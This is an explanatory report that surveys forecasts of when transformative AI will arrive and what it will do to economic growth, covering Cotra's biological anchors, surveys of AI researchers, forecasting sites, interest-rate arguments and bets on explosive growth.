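Young workers' employment in jobs exposed to AI should be an especially sensitive measure of its effects, because firms can stop hiring graduates long before they dismiss experienced staff. Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects in national labour-market data as muted so far and the evidence on starting pay in exposed occupations as mixed. Even a clear drop in junior hiring would not prove that AI was the cause, since firms also hire fewer beginners when interest rates are high or after they have hired too many people. The evidence would be more convincing if firms cut junior jobs exposed to AI while continuing to hire juniors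 for other work.

### Computing capacity and the need for robots

Computing capacity has grown faster than any other relevant measure. Davidson and colleagues cite figures showing that the stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. If that continued from mid-2026 to the start of 2030, capacity would grow 64-fold. In the extreme scenario, the amount of work done with AI rises about 21-fold over the same period. Chip supply therefore need not prevent the extreme scenario, unless companies keep most chips for research or each task comes to need much more computing power.

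But capacity is an input, and its growth shows how much companies are willing to spend. They would spend just as much if they were wrong about future demand. More capacity also doesn't by itself enable AI to do the jobs of the 38% of workers whose work the model treats as beyond its reach. For those jobs, the relevant measures are a robot's cost per hour of useful work and how long it can work without supervision. Both would have to improve quickly for the extreme scenario's growth to continue into the 2030s.

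### What would change first

Korinek told Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* that the next year or two would show how fast AI's abilities, use and productivity gains were growing. GDP will not be the first place to look, because nearly all of the difference between the scenarios' results appears after 2027. The amount of work done with AI diverges sooner. The curves that Korinek and colleagues use imply these shares of all paid work:

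| Date | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Mid-2027 | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| Mid-2028 | 2.6% | 5.3% | 12% |
| Start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

If the fast views are right, AI's share of work should roughly triple by mid-2027. Statisticians would miss this if they only counted firms that have tried AI. They would have to ask what fraction of each task people now do with AI, and how much of that work AI does alone.

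Hiring and pay in cognitive jobs should weaken next, relative to other jobs, and then productivity should grow unusually fast in the industries that use AI most. A recession or a financial shock could obscure all of these signals. The investment boom makes national growth figures hard to interpret until spending on data centres levels off. Growth should then slow if AI is mainly adding to demand, but if AI is replacing labour on a large scale, output should keep rising quickly without more hours of work.

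## What past and present forecasts of the date are worth

Until such signals appear, anyone who wants a date for transformative AI has to rely on forecasts. People have made them for more than sixty years, using personal judgement, trends in computing, surveys and bets. The best-known early forecasts were far too optimistic, but most forecasters in the past few years expected AI to gain new abilities later than it did. Very few forecasts of much faster economic growth can be checked yet, because most of the predicted dates are still in the future.

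### Early predictions

In 1960 Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He had some grounds for confidence, since he and Allen Newell had already helped write a program that proved theorems in logic. But logic has exact rules, which most work lacks, and no measurement supported the figure of twenty years. The two men were too optimistic even about chess. In 1958 they predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but no computer beat the champion in a match until 1997.

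Simon distinguished what machines could do from what they would be used to do. He expected people to stay in work even if machines could do everything, because people and machines would each specialise in what they did relatively well.

Extending a trend can fail as badly as personal judgement, though it looks more rigorous. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling of coal output and extended the acceleration to human thought. In 1909 he concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Later writers used trends in computer chips instead. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. Chips are more relevant to AI than coal, but a trend in chips gives a date only if one also knows how much computing power the predicted event requires.

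### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate that requirement by comparing AI with the brain. Her method, called "biological anchors", works as follows:

1. Estimate the brain's computing power. Cotra used about 10^15 operations a second.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. The lowest estimate, about 10^24 operations, is what a brain performs while a person grows up. The highest, about 10^41, is what all animal brains performed over the course of evolution. Most of the estimates in between assume a neural network of roughly the brain's size.
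3. Give each estimate a weight according to how plausible it seems.
4. Estimate how fast better algorithms reduce the requirement. Cotra assumed that it halves every two to three years.
5. Estimate how much computation a developer can afford. She assumed that its price halves every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion by 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to a limit of 1% of GDP.
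6. Find the year in which the affordable amount exceeds the requirement.

The result was a roughly even chance of transformative AI by about 2050. In simplified form,

years to go = log₂(computation required ÷ computation affordable) ÷ doublings per year

On Cotra's assumptions, algorithms and prices each contribute about 0.4 doublings a year and spending contributes 0.5, for a total of 1.3. A tenfold error in the requirement then moves the date by only about two and a half years. But the lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, which moves the date by 43 years even if spending never reaches its limit. The brain comparison therefore left the date very uncertain, and the forecast depended heavily on the weight given to each anchor.

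The lowest anchor has since failed, because developers passed 10^24 operations in 2022 without producing transformative AI. The assumption about algorithms was too cautious. According to the figures that Davidson and colleagues cite, the computing power needed to reach a given standard has fallen by two thirds a year, which is about 1.6 doublings in efficiency rather than the assumed 0.4. That change alone shortens a 30-year wait to about 16 years.

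Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022 because deep learning had kept improving and she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough, which is a lower bar. In late 2023 she gave a median of about 13 years for AI that could do nearly all remote jobs. Her dates moved partly because of new evidence and partly because she was forecasting an easier event.

Other people's inputs to such a model were even more cautious. Hadshar compared Epoch AI's default values with forecasts made in 2022 by superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The superforecasters expected algorithms to become 23% to 58% more efficient each year, compared with Epoch AI's range of 62% to 350%. They expected spending on training to grow by 6% to 11% a year, compared with Epoch AI's 34% to 91%. Putting the superforecasters' numbers into Cotra's method would give a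 much later date, regardless of what one assumed about brains.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts have repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. They ask some participants about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They ask others about "full automation of labor", meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people.

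Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the second should follow soon after the first. The 69-year gap suggests that most participants had no worked-out timetable in mind. They may have pictured abstract problems when they read "task" and nurses or plumbers when they read "occupation".

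The wording of the question also affects the forecast. Participants who are asked for the chance that an event will happen within, say, 20 years usually imply later dates than those who are asked for the year by which it will have a 50% chance of having happened. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each participant gives only three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Both steps require judgement, so the year in a headline depends partly on the analysts' choices.

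Researchers' forecasts also change between surveys in ways that are hard to interpret. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers surveyed for the first time in 2019 gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, close to the 2016 result. But those who had also answered in 2016 moved their combined date from 2062 to 2076. ChatGPT was released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the forecast date for machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier.

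AI researchers have been badly wrong about some specific abilities. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 of them was that AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Mathematics is unusually easy to check, so other dates in the surveys may not be as far off. Still, the error shows that expertise in building AI gave researchers little ability to predict when it would reach a particular milestone.

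### Forecasting sites and expert panels

On the forecasting website Metaculus, thousands of volunteers give probabilities and update them as news arrives. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Metaculus community expected "weakly general AI" in February 2028 and "general AI" in July 2033. The definition of "general AI" includes a robotics test. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that this definition is both too strict and too loose, because AI might do most remote work but fail the robotics test, or pass every test but be unable to sustain a long project or produce a new scientific insight. The volunteers also seem unusually interested in AI, which may make their dates earlier than other people's.

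Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for global risks, moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026. A three-year revision is large for an event Sentinel had expected in about five years.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, has obtained much later dates. Participants in its 2022 tournament estimated when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050. All the experts together, at most 15 people, gave 3% and 45.5%, and the five who specialised in the subject gave 9% and 46%.

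The institute now runs a regular panel of experts and superforecasters. It asked them whether, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists and, if so, when. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an expert median of 2050. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the panel defines AGI as AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's mathematical results.

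Questions about what a panel will agree on can eventually be settled, but readers easily misunderstand the answers. In an earlier report from the Forecasting Research Institute, the average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would say a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030 best matched events. The wording made this look like a 23% probability of rapid progress, and the institute corrected it after readers objected. The two are different because someone who was certain of slow progress could still expect 23% of colleagues to choose the rapid scenario.

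Lee contrasts the panel with the *State of AI Report 2026*, whose last prediction is simply "AGI 2027". The report's publisher grades its predictions every year, and counted two of last year's ten as right, five partly right and three wrong. But without a definition of AGI, nobody can say in advance what would make the 2027 prediction wrong.

A widely repeated figure has a similar weakness. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports the institute's finding that roughly four in five people in each group it surveyed thought life in late 2030 would resemble life in 2026. The article does not name the groups or quote the question, though it explains that the question was about how the world would look, not about GDP. Respondents could therefore have expected streets, homes and shops to look the same and still have expected AI to do most office work.

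### How recent forecasts have turned out

Forecasts of AI scores on standard tests have been fairly accurate about a year ahead. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for the best 2025 score on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, was 1.1, and the actual best was 1.13. On the coding test SWE-bench Verified, the forecast was 88% and the actual best was 80.9%.

Over longer periods, forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. Experts did better, and AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months. He had expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters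 expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. The questions covered climate, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, so the result is only weak evidence of which group forecasts AI better. It also doesn't show whose forecasts for 2050 are more accurate.

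Progress has been uneven across tasks. In January 2026 Cotra made ten predictions for the year. By August she judged, on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. AI was well ahead of her predictions in mathematics but still far from planning a wedding for 100 guests, which she had given a 20% chance. She noted that she had chosen the milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

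Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, correctly described chatbots, models that reason in writing and the rise of AI assistants, but that most of its predictions about politics and culture failed. A forecaster who has judged AI's abilities well therefore deserves some trust on when research will be automated, but much less on when growth will change.

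AI may eventually forecast the date of transformative AI better than people do. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions, but nobody knows how well this carries over to other kinds, such as what would follow if some event happened. The date of transformative AI also differs from standard questions in that they are settled soon and have many precedents.

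### Forecasts of growth

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 estimates of how much AI would add to yearly growth. Twelve of them lie between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points. The other two are 18 points, from Korinek and Suh, and 30 points, from Epoch AI's GATE model. Public forecasts from people at AI companies are closer to those two. Dario Amodei's, for example, is 10% to 15% a year.

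| Estimate | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.15 points |
| International Monetary Fund, for Europe | 0.2 points |
| OECD, for the G7 countries | 0.4–1.3 points |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points |
| Bank for International Settlements | 2.5 points |
| Korinek and Suh | 18 points |
| GATE | 30 points |

The highest number is more than 400 times the lowest, but the researchers were asking different questions. Korinek and Suh calculated what would happen if machines took over all work within 20 years, while Acemoglu assumed that AI would affect less than 5% of tasks within ten years. The 30 points are also the output of a model, whose lead developer, Ege Erdil, wrote that he did not personally predict such growth in the United States over the next ten years. Jones and Tonetti's date of around 2060 for an explosion likewise comes from a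 simulation and is not their forecast.

Much of the gap between economists and AI company employees disappears when researchers ask them the same questions. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute and academic partners, surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median person in each group expected much better AI by 2030 and American growth of 2.5% a year. The median forecast does not show that economists also gave a 14% chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid AI progress, in which they thought growth could rise a great deal.

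### What interest rates imply

If investors expected explosive growth, it should already affect the price of borrowing. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in 2023. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save now and good reason to borrow, so lenders can demand a higher real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. In the standard formula,

real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth of consumption

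where γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they become richer. With impatience at 1% and γ at one, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. An expected catastrophe would also raise rates, since there is no point in saving for a future one will not see. The three concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI of either kind within 30 years.

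Real interest rates are far below 31%. In late 2025, inflation-protected American government bonds yielded a little under 2% a year over ten years and about 2.5% over thirty. Investors were clearly not *certain* of explosive growth, but these yields are weaker evidence that they had ruled it out.

Chow and colleagues explain that, under uncertainty, investors weight each possible future by how much they would value extra money in it. Suppose they see a 20% chance of 30% growth throughout the next ten years and otherwise expect 2%. A bond is worth most to them if growth stays slow, so the slow future dominates its price. With γ at one, the ten-year rate rises by about 2 points, compared with 5.6 if one averages the growth rates. Even unlimited growth in the fast case would raise it by only 2.3 points. Over thirty years, the same 20% chance could raise the annual rate by at most about 0.8 points,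 which is easy to miss among other influences on interest rates.

Real interest rates also depend on government deficits, central bank policy and borrowing to build data centres, so a rise would not prove that investors expected explosive growth. The formula also assumes that people generally will share in the growth. Workers who fear losing their wages to machines have a reason to save more, which pushes rates down. Wealthy investors may want to own as much capital as possible when growth takes off.

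Investors could also be wrong. Anyone who thinks so can bet on higher rates, but the bet pays off early only if other investors change their minds. Otherwise, the person betting gets the money when they are already rich, or never gets it. Few people would risk much on those terms, so a small number of well-informed believers may not move the market. The test measures what wealthy investors expect, and investors have no better record on this question than AI researchers.

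### Moll's bet on growth

A direct bet avoids most of these complications. Under the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, agreed in August 2026, Benjamin Moll wins unless American real GDP per person, in some quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics some day include AI systems.

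Moll staked $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill. Andrew Ho joined Moll's side with $200,000 against a total of $50,000 from Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. By November, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), Moll's possible loss had grown to $80,000 and the possible gain to $20,000, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now on MacAskill's side and the economist Robin Hanson on Moll's.

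At odds of four to one, both sides break even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%. Moll presumably thinks the chance is lower and MacAskill that it is higher, so the odds don't reveal either one's estimate. A growth explosion would also make money worth less to whoever had bet on it. If each dollar were worth half as much, betting on fast growth would make sense only if its chance were above one in three.

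The threshold is very high. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, total GDP grows by 15.4% in 2030, which is almost exactly at the threshold after subtracting population growth. Moll would win even if growth were 10% a year from 2029 on, contradicting his expectation of 4% to 5%, or if an explosion began in 2034. *Explosive Growth Bet* describes an older bet with a later deadline and a higher threshold. Matthew Barnett wins it against Ted Sanders if world output or energy use exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30% before 2043.

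### Different events, different dates

The table groups the forecasts by the kind of event.

| Source | Date made | Event forecast | Median or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Metaculus, in *Futures of Intelligence* | February 2026 | Weakly general AI | February 2028 |
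| Metaculus, in *Futures of Intelligence* | February 2026 | General AI, including a robotics test | July 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | October 2022 | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 |
| Cotra, biological anchors | 2020 | A developer can afford to train transformative AI | About 2050 |
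| Herbert Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any human work | By 1980 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, economists | 2026 | Yearly American growth by 2030 | 2.5% |
| Moll and Imas | September 2026 | Growth above 10% within 10–15 years | Extremely unlikely |
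| *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* | August 2026 | Growth of 15% per person in one year by the end of 2033 | Break-even at 20% |

The sharpest apparent conflict is between AI forecasters who say 2027 and economists who expect ordinary growth in 2030, and it arises largely because they are forecasting different events. Both could be right if AI took over research next year and the economy needed several more years to respond. Different events also explain the five-year gap between the two Metaculus dates and the 69-year gap between the two AI Impacts dates.

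Forecasters at the AI Futures Project give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. That milestone is at least as demanding as the expert panel's AGI, for which the median forecast is 2050. The panel answered half a year earlier, its members may be slow to agree that AGI exists, and the AI Futures Project assumes no deliberate slowdown. These differences might account for a few years, but the two groups still disagree by well over a decade about when AI will have these abilities.

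The disagreement about growth may be smaller than it sounds. Someone who put the chance of a year with 15% growth by 2033 at 25% would want MacAskill's side of the bet, and someone who put that chance at 15% would want Moll's.
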